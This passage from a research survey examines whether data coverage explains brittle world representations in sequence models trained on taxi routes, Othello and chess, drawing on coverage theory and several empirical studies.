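A model that gives positive probability to exactly the valid tokens after every valid prefix provably generates exactly the valid sequences. It also accepts the same continuations after any two prefixes that reach the same state. The Connect-4 example shows that a model can be nearly right about the next token and still be far from having these properties.

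The third claim needs evidence about the network itself. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict the hidden state from the network's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network's output might depend on other information, as Balogh and Jelasity found for most of their chess models. To test whether an encoding affects the output, researchers have to change the encoding and see whether the output changes as expected.

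Coverage theorems mainly address the first claim, and usually only as an average over some distribution of sequences. Soundness concerns every valid sequence, including the rarest. A bound on the average can still establish soundness if the validity of the model's output depends only on the hidden state. Suppose every possible hidden state makes up at least 0.1% of the recorded steps, and the model's output is invalid at fewer than 0.1% of those steps. The output must then be valid in every state, because an invalid output in even one state would affect at least 0.1% of the steps. This argument fails if outputs can differ between prefixes that lead to the same hidden state, because an invalid output after one rare prefix hardly affects the average.

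Consistency makes hidden-state coverage useful, so the theorems assume it instead of proving it. They do imply a weak form of it when the data cover both prefixes. If the model's probabilities after each prefix are within 0.01 of the correct ones, and the correct probabilities are the same for both prefixes, the model's two predictions differ by at most 0.02. The theorems do not address the third claim, because they describe a model only by its inputs and outputs.

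### Coverage as a property of a pretrained model

Research on language models also uses "coverage" for the probability that a trained model gives to good responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study what pretraining must achieve for later methods to work. One such method, Best-of-N, draws $N$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. If a good response is too improbable, none of the $N$ attempts will produce it. They define the *coverage profile* of a model $\hat\pi$ relative to a distribution $\pi$ of responses as

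$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

where $\mu$ is now the distribution of prompts and $y$ is a whole response. Despite the name, a lower value is better. A response with probability 0.1 under $\pi$ and 0.0005 under the model has a ratio of 200, so it counts as missed for $N=100$ but not for $N=1{,}000$. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed.

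Their main theorem shows that next-token training can achieve a good coverage profile even when the usual measure of fit looks poor. In one experiment, transformers learned to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution grew in proportion to the path length, but the coverage profile did not. In another experiment, 90% of the graphs followed one rule for choosing paths and 10% followed the opposite rule. Late in training, the divergence kept falling while the coverage profile got worse, because the model was losing the rarer rule.

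The profile and the concentrability coefficient both use a ratio of probabilities, but the coefficient measures whether a dataset contains what a policy does, while the profile measures whether a model gives enough probability to what the data contain. Chen, Huang and colleagues assume that the data already include good responses for the task and that prompts come from the same distribution in pretraining and post-training. A model could therefore have an excellent profile and still fail after a detour that never occurs in those prompts. Chen, Huang and colleagues leave open how to define a "semantic" coverage that accounts for the model's representations.

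*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses another term, "module coverage", in studying how models generalise to new combinations of tasks. Below, coverage again means coverage by the training data.

### Four predictions

If sequence models fail in unfamiliar situations because of poor coverage, experiments on routes and games should confirm the following predictions. Theorems only partly support each one.

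1. *Failures become more common further from the training states.* This is an informal extrapolation. The theorems show that the guarantee weakens as the coefficient grows, but an actual model may do much better than its guarantee. A ratio of frequencies also doesn't measure distance. A more precise test would compare new routes through busy junctions with new routes through rare ones. A model that treats equivalent prefixes alike should do well on the first kind. If it fails on both, good coverage of hidden states is not helping it.

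2. *Broader data of equal size reduce these failures.* A theorem supports this if the broader data lower the coefficient by more than they raise the training error. For example, a coefficient of 1,000 and a training error of 0.0005 allow an error of 0.5 on the test sequences. With a coefficient of 10, the bound falls to 0.02 even if the training error rises to 0.002. That the actual error falls too is an extrapolation. The prediction also concerns valid outputs, not skilful ones, since random legal moves show what is possible but not what an expert would choose. The results of Chang and colleagues suggest that broader data help most when different routes to a junction share several continuations.

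3. *Adding recoveries helps.* A model cannot delete a wrong turn from its prefix, so recovery can only mean returning to a familiar hidden state, for instance by driving round the block. If the added detours come from the same distribution as those in the test, the usual bounds apply directly. DAgger's guarantee applies if the detours are the model's own mistakes and an expert labels every prefix. Benefits for other kinds of detour are an extrapolation, because they depend on whether the model treats the new prefixes like familiar ones. The theorem about noise injection gives no support here, because it assumes smooth dynamics and continuous actions.

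4. *Changing only the training objective matters less than changing the data.* No objective can guarantee the right answer in both versions of the city with junction J, because the recordings are identical. This follows from the theory, but the general ranking of data above objectives does not. On fixed recordings, Foster, Block and Misra improve the worst-case bound by a factor of $H$ by using log loss instead of counting wrong actions. An objective can also favour simpler functions, which may happen to be the right ones. A fair test has to keep the information in the training data the same. One of Balogh and Jelasity's objectives trains the model on all legal moves after each prefix instead of the one recorded move, and another adds the true board position. Both use the same games but give the model extra labels, so they change the data as well as the objective.

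## Tests on sequence models trained on routes and games

The best-known experiments compare a model trained on purposeful behaviour with one trained on random behaviour. Most also change the amount of data, so the effect of broader state coverage is hard to isolate.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They built two datasets by generating routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. One contains the shortest routes, and the other, called "noisy", contains the shortest routes under 50 random versions of the traffic. A third dataset doesn't use the taxi rides and consists of random walks of 3 to 100 moves. Each training sequence lists the origin, the destination and the compass directions of the route, and a transformer learns to predict the next token.

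On held-out routes, the most probable next move was legal nearly 100% of the time for all three models. Vafa and colleagues therefore added tests of longer continuations. In the *compression* test, two different routes of equal length lead to the same intersection, with the same destination. The model generates 30 continuations of one route, using only tokens with a probability above 1%. The pair passes if all of these tokens also have a probability above 1% after the other route. The *distinction* test uses two different states and considers continuations that are valid from the first but not the second. It measures recall, the share of these continuations that the model also accepts from the first state but not the second.

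They also forced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, a random legal move replaced the model's choice, and the model had to find its way from there.

| Training routes | Training tokens | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid rides, 1% detours | Valid rides, 10% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
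| Noisy shortest | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Without detours, between 96% and 99% of rides were valid. A typical shortest route has about 39 moves, so at a detour rate of 1%, only about a third of rides would contain at least one replaced move. At that rate, 31% of the shortest-path model's rides were invalid, which suggests that a single forced move was often enough to cause an illegal move later.

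The random-walk model did best and had the broadest data, but it also had the most data and a network 17 times larger than the shortest-path model's. The model trained on the noisy dataset helps to separate these factors. It was as large as the random-walk model, and its dataset had 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path dataset, but it handled detours no better than the shortest-path model. It also processed more tokens in total than the random-walk model (8.4 billion against 4.7 billion), because it went through its data five times and the random-walk model only once. More data of the same kind therefore did not produce the improvement. The comparison supports the prediction about broader data, but the prediction is for datasets of equal size, and the random-walk data contain almost three times as many distinct tokens as the noisy data.

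All three models also did worse when Vafa and colleagues chose origins and destinations at random across Manhattan. The share of valid rides fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80%. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines where the random-walk model fails on such trips. Its training rides typically start 9 moves from the destination, but the new trips started a median of 32 moves away, and the model made an illegal move on 8.5% of them. Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures largely to states at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 moves from the destination. These make up 0.1% of states on training-like rides and 5.4% on the new trips. This supports the prediction that failures become more common away from the training states.

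A low compression score can result from difficult continuations, even when the model correctly represents its location after both routes. In one test, moving the destination further away while keeping pairs of routes fixed lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17. The correct shared intersection could still be identified from the model's activations after both routes in 99.8% of cases.

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained identical small transformers on one million examples each, using 4×4 grids with new square names in each example. One model learned to continue random walks. Another learned to produce the shortest path between two squares after seeing a walk that visited every square exactly once. On 5×5 grids, the random-walk model predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time, while the shortest-path model solved only 3.6% of trips from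 one edge to the opposite one. These figures are not directly comparable, because finding a whole path is harder than taking one legal step and the random walks were also much longer.

A third model in the same experiments gives a fairer comparison because the task stayed the same. Baumgartner and colleagues continued training the shortest-path model with random walks as context, and it then solved 78% of the edge-to-edge trips, although the extra training may account for part of the gain. None of these route experiments added detours to expert routes while keeping the dataset size fixed, which would test the prediction about recoveries.

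### Othello and the effect of dataset size

In an early comparison of expert and random data, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained one transformer on about 112,000 championship Othello games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On unseen games of the kind each was trained on, the most probable move was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship model and 0.01% for the random-game model. Vafa and colleagues later applied their tests to both models. The compression score was 0.00 for the championship model and 0.98 for the random-game model. With random detours on 10% of moves, 5% of the championship model's games were valid, compared with 97% of the random-game model's.

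But the random dataset was almost 180 times larger. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained several kinds of model on equal numbers of games from the two sources. A GPT-2 model with no language pretraining made illegal moves 17.7% of the time with 20,000 championship games and 26.8% with 20,000 random ones. The other six architectures also made more errors with random games. Even with 200,000 random games, the GPT-2 model's error rate was 13.6%, compared with 5.6% for the full championship dataset, which is smaller. The low error of Li and colleagues' random model therefore owed much to the amount of data.

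This does not refute the prediction about breadth, because Yuan and Søgaard tested each model only on its own kind of game. Expert games are more predictable, so a model can reach a low error on them sooner. The prediction concerns games unlike those in training, and the Othello experiments include no comparison at equal size on such games.

Li and colleagues also ran a test that bears on the difference between prefixes and hidden states. They removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the random training data, then tested the model on games that began with that move. Only 0.02% of the model's moves were illegal, although it had seen none of these prefixes. Different openings can lead to the same board, so the remaining games still covered some of the positions. With broad data, the model evidently did not need to have seen a game's prefix to play legal moves.

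### Chess against opponents that make only legal moves

Balogh and Jelasity tested soundness by searching for sequences of legal moves after which a model makes an illegal move. They trained 24 chess models of 86 million parameters, one for each combination of six datasets and four objectives. Three datasets contain random legal games, with 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games respectively. The three curated datasets contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games in which the chess engine Stockfish played White, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No training game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

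One of the four objectives is ordinary next-token prediction, and another trains the model to give equal probability to all legal choices. The other two each combine one of these with predicting the board position.

On unseen games like those in training, the models with the three largest datasets made legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time. For the main test, Balogh and Jelasity set up each game with 10 moves from the model's training data and then let it play Black against an opponent that made only legal moves. The model always chose its most probable token. The opponent succeeded if the model ever made an illegal move or declared the game over too early. They played 1,000 such games for each pairing and also tried longer, random openings on the Lichess model. The table shows how often each opponent succeeded against models trained on next-token prediction:

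| How the opponent chooses its legal move | 10 million random games | Lichess | Lichess, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| Most probable according to the model | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| Least probable according to the model | 51.6% | 6–7% | 37.4% |
| Causes the largest error in a probe of the board position | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| Makes an illegal reply most probable | 97.2% | 38–39% | 86.4% |

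None of the 24 models is sound. For most of them, at least one opponent succeeded in nearly every game. The Lichess model looks much better than the rest, but it still makes an illegal move about 0.15% of the time on test games. Games against the random opponent lasted about 50 moves, half of them made by the model. If its errors were independent and as frequent as on test games, about 4% of these games would contain an illegal move by the model. The random opponent succeeded more than twice as often as that, and the strongest opponent about ten times as often.

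A variant of the opponent that maximises the total probability of all illegal replies, rather than the probability of the most likely one, succeeded against the Lichess model in 48.1% of games. When the Lichess model played both sides, it broke a rule in 42.7% of games, compared with 26.3% for the model trained on 10 million random games.

However, many of the Lichess model's failures may come from imitating its training data accurately. About 70% of the Lichess training games stop before the rules require it, usually because a player resigns after a blunder. When the opponent played moves the model itself preferred, the model ended the game too early in 21.2% of games and made an illegal move in 3.0%. Ending a game where a person would have resigned counts as a failure of soundness, but it does not show that the model tracked the board position incorrectly.

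### Equal numbers of random and expert games

The two datasets of 500,000 games differ in breadth but not in size, and the comparison seems to favor the narrower one. The random opponent beat the next-token model trained on random games 95.4% of the time and the one trained on curated games 82.3% of the time. A random opponent leads to positions like those in the random games, so under coverage theory the model trained on them should have lost less often. The models were almost equally accurate on their own test games, with 96.3% and 96.4% legal moves.

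Success is cumulative, though, so a model that plays longer games has more chances to fail. The way the model picks its moves matters too:

| Against a random opponent | Trained on random games | Trained on curated games |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent succeeds | 95.4% | 82.3% |
| Average length after the opening | 79.0 moves | 65.4 moves |
| Successes per 100 moves played | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| Success through an illegal move | 60.9% | 72.4% |
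| Success through a wrongly predicted ending | 25.1% | 3.5% |
| Opponent succeeds when the model samples from its four most probable tokens | 96.3% | 95.4% |

The two models failed about equally often per move played. One likely reason for the difference in length is that a model trained on strong games can checkmate a random opponent before making a mistake.

The order reverses if only illegal moves count. The two kinds of failure in the table do not add up to the total, but the reversal would hold even if all of the random-trained model's unclassified failures were illegal moves. Its figure would then rise only to 70.3%, still below 72.4%.

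Always choosing the most probable token also favours the curated model. Training on strong games concentrates probability on a few good moves, and only the top one has to be legal. Training on random games spreads probability over all legal moves, which leaves a smaller margin between the best legal move and an illegal one. When Balogh and Jelasity sampled from each model's four most probable tokens instead, the gap between the models shrank from 13 percentage points to less than one.

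The headline figures therefore do not show that models learn the rules better from expert data, but the corrected figures only weakly support the prediction that broader data reduce failures. The model trained on random games made fewer illegal moves but failed about as often per move overall. Breadth had a clearer effect when Balogh and Jelasity compared the legal moves with the moves to which each model gave at least 1% probability. Models trained on random games matched the legal set more closely. A model trained on expert games can still stay within the rules for a long time by predicting one legal move in each familiar position.

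### Unfamiliar openings and overlong games

The Lichess model's advantage shrinks when the game starts in an unfamiliar way. The strongest opponent succeeded in 38–39% of games with openings from the training data, but in 66.7% after 20 random opening moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. With 1,000 games per test, these differences are too large to be due to chance. They are the chess experiments' main evidence for the prediction that failures become more frequent with distance from the training data.

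The random openings differed from the familiar ones in length as well as familiarity. They were 20 to 60 moves long instead of 10, so play began later in the game. Longer openings leave fewer moves before the 150-move limit, which should reduce failures, but positions after 60 random moves may be harder to play legally. Testing 60-move openings from human games would show how much of the failure rate is due to unfamiliarity. The experiment also does not separate the effect of unfamiliar prefixes from that of unfamiliar boards, because 60 random moves nearly always produce both.

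The model trained on 10 million random games lost to the strongest opponent 97.2% of the time from its own training openings, more often than the Lichess model did after 60 random moves. About half of those losses were wrongly predicted endings. The Lichess model had more training games, but this evidence suggests that broad data do not protect a model from an opponent that searches for its weak points.

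A separate failure appears once a game passes 150 moves, the maximum length in the training data. Many models then suddenly become extremely unreliable, especially those trained on large datasets to predict all legal moves. The board hardly changes between move 149 and move 151, so unfamiliar board positions cannot explain a sudden collapse, but the prefix becomes longer than any in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the models do not rely on an abstract board position that is independent of sequence length.

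The network's design contributes to this, because GPT-2 learns a separate code for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusts the codes for places that no training game reaches. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 further models with the LLaMA architecture, which encodes places by a general rule. Some of these could make legal moves beyond move 150, but they were also biased towards the trained length. They were even less sound overall, and most of their errors came before move 150. In both architectures, good coverage of boards was not enough for the models to generalize to prefixes of a new length.

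### Changing the training objective

The collapse at move 150 also distorts comparisons between training objectives. The random opponent succeeded in 91.4% of games against the Lichess model trained to predict all legal moves, compared with 10.7% against the model trained on next-token prediction. But games against the legal-move model lasted 132 moves on average after the opening, compared with 50 for the next-token model. In Balogh and Jelasity's breakdown, illegal moves and wrong endings account for only 16.7 of the 91.4 percentage points. The rest probably comes from games that ran past the length the model was trained on.

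Against the random opponent, training on all legal moves had mixed effects on the number of illegal moves per move played, calculated from that breakdown. The rate fell by about 40% with the Stockfish games and 46% with 10 million random games, but rose slightly with the Lichess games and by about 80% with the 500,000 curated games. Adding board prediction as a training task made little difference to soundness, even though the added probe then recovered the board almost perfectly in models trained on large datasets.

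More data had a more consistent effect. Increasing the training set from 500,000 to 10 million random games lowered the random opponent's success rate against the next-token model from 95.4% to 67.3%. The model's losses from illegal moves fell from 60.9% to 9.3% of all games. This fits the prediction that data matter more than the objective, but the improvement came from a larger quantity of data, not greater breadth.

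Beckmann and colleagues report a fairer comparison on the taxi map, using an objective that also trains the network to predict its own next internal state. Unlike Balogh and Jelasity's alternative objectives, it needs no extra labels. With the same random walks and network size, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 96.7% to 97.3%, and success with adversarial detours rose from 77.5% to 78.5%. When the training data for a larger network changed from noisy shortest paths to random walks, these measures rose from 74.7% to 91.5% and from 0.2% to 63.1%. The change of data had a far larger effect than the change of objective, though the random-walk dataset was also larger. Network size mattered too, since the smaller network trained on random walks handled detours better than the larger one.

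### Varying breadth while holding size fixed

Experiments in other domains control the amount of data more carefully. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) trained DreamZero, a model that predicts both video and robot actions, on either 500 hours of varied recordings or 500 hours in which the robot repeated 70 tasks with objects in similar positions. DreamZero scored 50% on generalisation tests with the varied data and 33% with the repetitive data. *Beyond Validation Loss* compared two dynamics models that differed only in how varied their 1,000 extra episodes were, and its results also fit the prediction about breadth.

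Adding more data of the same kind often helps less than adding more varied data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained sequence models to control teams of simulated warehouse robots. More recorded steps from the same tasks improved performance on those tasks, but performance on held-out tasks levelled off, and adding new tasks helped more. Yin and colleagues found that their robot video model kept improving as the amount of varied robot play data grew to 30 hours. They contrast such data with data that repeatedly sample narrow, successful behaviour.

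A small amount of variety can be enough when the learner generates its own states. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) varied the number of mathematics questions a student model answered for a teacher to score. With a single question, the student's answers covered 71.5% of the states reached with the full dataset. With 16 different questions, coverage rose to 98.9% and accuracy matched training on the full dataset.

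In other studies, more diverse training data helped only beyond a threshold or after long training. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each training task corresponds to a direction in space, and a transformer has to infer the task from examples in its input. It handled very different directions only when the training directions spread to about 120 degrees, and adding layers did not change this threshold. *Facts in Stats* (2025) varied the diversity of contexts in which a transformer saw facts. With very little diversity, the model could not recall the facts in unfamiliar contexts, whether it had 1, 4 or 10 layers. The highest diversity gave the best results only after long training, and moderate diversity was better before that. A comparison that stops training early can therefore underestimate the benefit of diverse data.

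The size and design of the model can matter as much as the data. DreamZero scored 50% with 14 billion parameters and 21% with 5 billion, a larger difference than the one between training on varied and repetitive data. Robot models that, unlike DreamZero, predict actions without generating video made no progress on the tasks after training on the varied data, even when they were as large as DreamZero.

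Random behaviour is not always the most useful way to get broad state coverage. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) trained language models to predict what happens in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, before reinforcement learning on the same puzzle. Models that learned to predict from random moves went on to play substantially worse than models that learned from their own moves. The random version also replaced the model's written reasoning with one fixed sentence, which may partly explain the worse play. But random moves rarely solve a puzzle, so they can miss the states that matter most, as Hansen and Wang found when comparing data sources for video models.

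Enough narrow data can make up for its lack of breadth. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) trained a dynamics model on expert routes through a small maze of four rooms. With 150 routes, the model predicted the expert's usual next position whatever action it was given. With 300,000 routes from the same expert, it predicted the result of every action almost perfectly. This is consistent with coverage theory if the expert sometimes deviates from its usual choice, because the error bound depends on the concentrability coefficient divided by the number of samples. An action that appears in one route in a thousand is probably missing from 150 routes but appears in about 300 of 300,000.

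## What coverage does not explain about brittle world representations

The route and game experiments broadly fit the explanation that expert recordings leave out most of the world, so a model trained on them gets the missing parts wrong. But coverage theory does not fully prove this explanation, and some failures occur even when the data are broad.

### Losing a guarantee is not the same as failing

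An infinite concentrability coefficient removes the upper bound on a model's error, but the actual error may still be zero. For example, a model that adds up the blocks travelled remains right after any detour in a city that is a regular grid. The Othello model that had never seen one of the four opening moves also played almost perfectly after that move.

A bound can also be weak because of the method of analysis, as with importance sampling in Jiang and Xie's one-state example. Lower bounds concern the worst problem in a family, so they do not predict failure in a particular case. Two cities fit the recordings of junction J, and no learner can be right about both, but one that treats the two routes alike will be right if they do meet.

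Coverage shows which cases the recorded data leave undetermined, where the result depends on the learner's inductive biases. Chang and colleagues deliberately removed other sources of generalisation from their tasks, and their transformer stayed at chance outside coverage. Streets and board games, however, have regularities that a learner could use to fill the gaps. In those domains, poor coverage explains a failure only together with an account of why the model did not use those regularities.

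Coverage also depends on what counts as missing from the training data. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* proposes that a new combination is truly unfamiliar only if its overall effect differs from that of every training combination. By this standard, a new route to a familiar junction still counts as familiar. If a model handles the junction well after one route and badly after another, a shortage of data about the junction cannot fully explain the difference.

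### Broad data and the number of possible games

Training data generated by random legal play could include any valid sequence of chess moves within the length limit. Yet Balogh and Jelasity's strongest opponent beat each of the twelve models trained on random games at least 97% of the time.

A positive probability can still be too small to matter. If each position has 30 legal moves, a random player makes any particular choice with probability 1/30, so an opponent who makes ten deliberate choices multiplies the coefficient over prefixes by $30^{10}$, or about 590 trillion. The largest random dataset contains 969 million moves, so the opponent can easily steer the game away from everything in it.

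This reply is sound, but it could be used to excuse almost any failure in chess, where nearly every long game is new. A world small enough to cover completely allows a stricter test. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random walks along a line of up to five positions. Each move is left, right or stay, and a walk cannot go past either end. With five positions, there are 13 valid pairs of position and move, and each makes up about 1/13 of the steps in a long walk. No policy's coefficient over these pairs can be much above 13, and the 10 million training tokens contain each pair hundreds of thousands of times. All five types of network made legal moves 100% of the time, as one would expect from coverage theory.

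### The same games with a different objective

Models trained on the same games can fail at different rates, so the visited states alone do not determine the outcome. When Balogh and Jelasity trained models to predict all legal moves instead of the one recorded move, the rate of illegal moves fell for some datasets and rose for others. The models' ability to recognise checkmate and stalemate also changed. With the Lichess games, the share of finished games in which the model predicted the end at the right point, and nowhere earlier, rose from 31% to 61%. With 10 million random games it hardly changed, and with the 500,000 curated games it fell from 4% to zero.

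A defender of the coverage explanation could reply that the extra labels supply state-action pairs missing from the recordings. With the new objective, the model also no longer has to predict early resignations, which may explain much of the improvement with the Lichess games.

Coverage does not explain why adding the true board position as a training target made so little difference to soundness. The error bounds are consistent with this result because they multiply the coverage coefficient by the training error, which depends on the objective, the network and the optimisation. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly classifies an error as a coverage failure only if the relevant conditions were absent from the data, and puts errors that arise despite adequate coverage in separate categories.

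### Skilled play may need only part of the state

Next-token training penalises every move that the expert did not make. If a position has 30 legal moves and strong players choose among three of them, training pushes the probabilities of the other 27 towards zero, along with those of all illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity point out that the model then cannot distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. It can predict skilled play very well without encoding the details that make a bad move legal.

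Valid examples never show directly that something is forbidden. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no learner can be sure of recovering the exact set of valid sequences from samples, even if a finite automaton generates those sequences. Soundness is a weaker goal, and later work shows it is achievable in principle. Random legal play provides better indirect evidence of which moves are forbidden than expert play does. A move that never appears in thousands of random choices from the same position is almost certainly illegal, but a move missing from expert games may just be bad.

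This also affects what tests of world representations measure. A model that perfectly imitates a driver who always takes the shortest route assigns most legal streets a probability near zero. The distinction test of Vafa and colleagues, which uses a 1% probability threshold, would give this model a low score even though it predicts the driver correctly.

Common chess openings could help separate this explanation from a shortage of recorded positions. If the shortage is the cause, a model should distinguish legal from illegal moves well in positions that occur thousands of times. If the cause is that predicting skilled play doesn't require this distinction, the model should give bad legal moves and illegal moves similarly tiny probabilities, however often the position occurs. Poor coverage of state-action *pairs* is harder to rule out, because the bad moves are missing from the data under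 both explanations.

### Collections of local rules

A network may also track the board through many partial rules instead of one general procedure. The best-known evidence comes from OthelloGPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on random Othello games. A 2024 analysis concluded that the model was probably a "bag of heuristics", though it could not rule out that the network had also learned a compact algorithm. One neuron follows roughly this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. The rule applies only to this part of the board, and because it does not depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, it is sometimes wrong and other neurons have to outweigh it.

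Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the board and the latest move. In one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees kept legal-move accuracy high, while deleting them reduced it sharply.

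In a more specific test, Singh and colleagues deleted only the neurons linked to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons affect the patterns their trees describe, but other mechanisms must contribute, since most moves kept much of their probability. Singh and colleagues point to later work on circuits that track changes of ownership across the board. These circuits do not fit the explanation based on local rules. A write-up of a bachelor's thesis, *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, describes flips more systematically, by square, direction and number of discs turned.

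Local rules are not necessarily a sign of poor data. OthelloGPT has only eight layers, so it cannot update the whole board one move at a time through a 60-move game, as a person would. Applying many partial rules in parallel may be a practical substitute, and these rules rarely produce an illegal move in ordinary random games.

Local rules and poor coverage would cause many of the same failures, because positions where several rules are wrong at once are usually rare in training. Researchers could use Othello's symmetry to separate the two explanations by finding a pattern that causes errors in all four corners, then adding training games that contain it in only one. The model should improve in every corner if it has learned a general rule, but mainly in that one if it has learned separate local rules. Researchers could also compare equally rare positions. If errors depend on which local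 patterns occur together, and not on how rare the whole position is, counting positions is the wrong way to measure coverage.

### Predictors that merge different states

A network may encode only the distinctions that its training task requires. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this with an *inductive-bias probe*, which examines how a trained network generalises from a small amount of new data. For the line of five positions, the test works as follows:

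1. Assign each position a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Train the network further on 100 examples of move sequences, each with the label of the position where it ends.
3. Record the labels that the network predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels.

If the network generalises by position, two sequences that end at the same position should always get the same prediction. Sequences that end at different positions should often get different ones. Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state after sequence $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the prediction after training on dataset $D$. The two scores are

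$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\left[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\right],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\Pr\left[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\right].$$

R-IB measures whether the network makes similar predictions for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it makes different predictions for inputs with different states. Both are scaled so that 0 means no information about the state and 1 is perfect. In the table, "pretrained" networks had first learned to predict the next move, and "untrained" ones had not. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time.

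| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Pretraining thoroughly covered every position on the line, and 100 new examples are enough to label each of the five positions many times. Yet the transformer often gave different labels to sequences that ended at the same position. The LSTM trained on the same walks and did much better, so the data alone cannot explain the transformer's result. Scores also fell as the line grew from two positions to five, even though millions of tokens were still enough to cover five positions many times.

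The errors were related to which moves were legal. Networks were more likely to give two positions the same label if both allowed the same moves, as the three middle positions do. In Othello, a network trained further to predict the board often got the board wrong, but the board it predicted still had exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

In another experiment, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned from 10 million simulated solar systems to predict planetary positions almost perfectly. Vafa, Chang and colleagues then trained it further to predict gravitational forces and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Instead of Newton's law, they found a different, meaningless formula for each of five random samples of solar systems. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that was given the true state. Formulas fitted to poor predictions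 can vary by chance, so these results do not prove that the transformer holds five separate laws. But the test systems were not unusual compared with those in pretraining, so unfamiliar orbits are not an obvious cause of the failure.

Coverage theorems concern the task the network was trained on, and the networks made only legal moves on the line, so their brittle representations do not contradict the theory. However, good coverage for one task does not guarantee a representation that is useful for another. To test the two explanations on the original task, researchers could keep the recorded sequences fixed and require predictions that depend on differences between states with the same legal moves. If the representation improves, the old task required too little, but if it improves only when the network sees more examples of neglected states, coverage is the better explanation.

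### When the network encodes the board but does not use it

Probes can recover the board from OthelloGPT's activations, and editing those activations provides evidence that the network uses this encoding to choose its moves. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) changed the activations along directions found by probes, and the model then almost always chose moves that were legal on the edited board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a one-layer Othello network encodes the board, but only deeper networks use the encoding for their predictions.

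When Balogh and Jelasity's chess models make illegal moves, their activations often seem to contain enough information to rule those moves out. Even when joint training made the probe that recovers the board from the Lichess model's activations almost perfect, the model's moves agreed with the legal moves much less closely. When an opponent that maximises the probe's error forced illegal moves from models trained on the large datasets, only 2–19% of these moves would have been legal on the board that the probe recovered.

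Balogh and Jelasity also compared the direction of activation change that would improve the probe with the direction that would improve next-token prediction. The two were almost perpendicular, but random directions in 768 dimensions usually are too, so this only shows that the two tasks have little in common at the layer they examined. They examined the last layer, whereas in the Othello study the board was complete and in use in the middle layers. The chess models may have used the board in earlier layers but not in the last. Editing the middle layers would test this more directly.

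Coverage theory cannot determine whether a network uses an internal representation of the board, since two networks that give the same probabilities after every sequence have the same guarantees even if only one of them uses such a representation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) also allows for a network that uses brittle heuristics alongside a world model that explains only part of its behaviour.

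### What competence at many goals implies

Under some conditions, an agent's behaviour must contain a model of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. The goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or either-or choices between such sequences. The agent must achieve each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability, where $\delta$ is now a failure rate. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with

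$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

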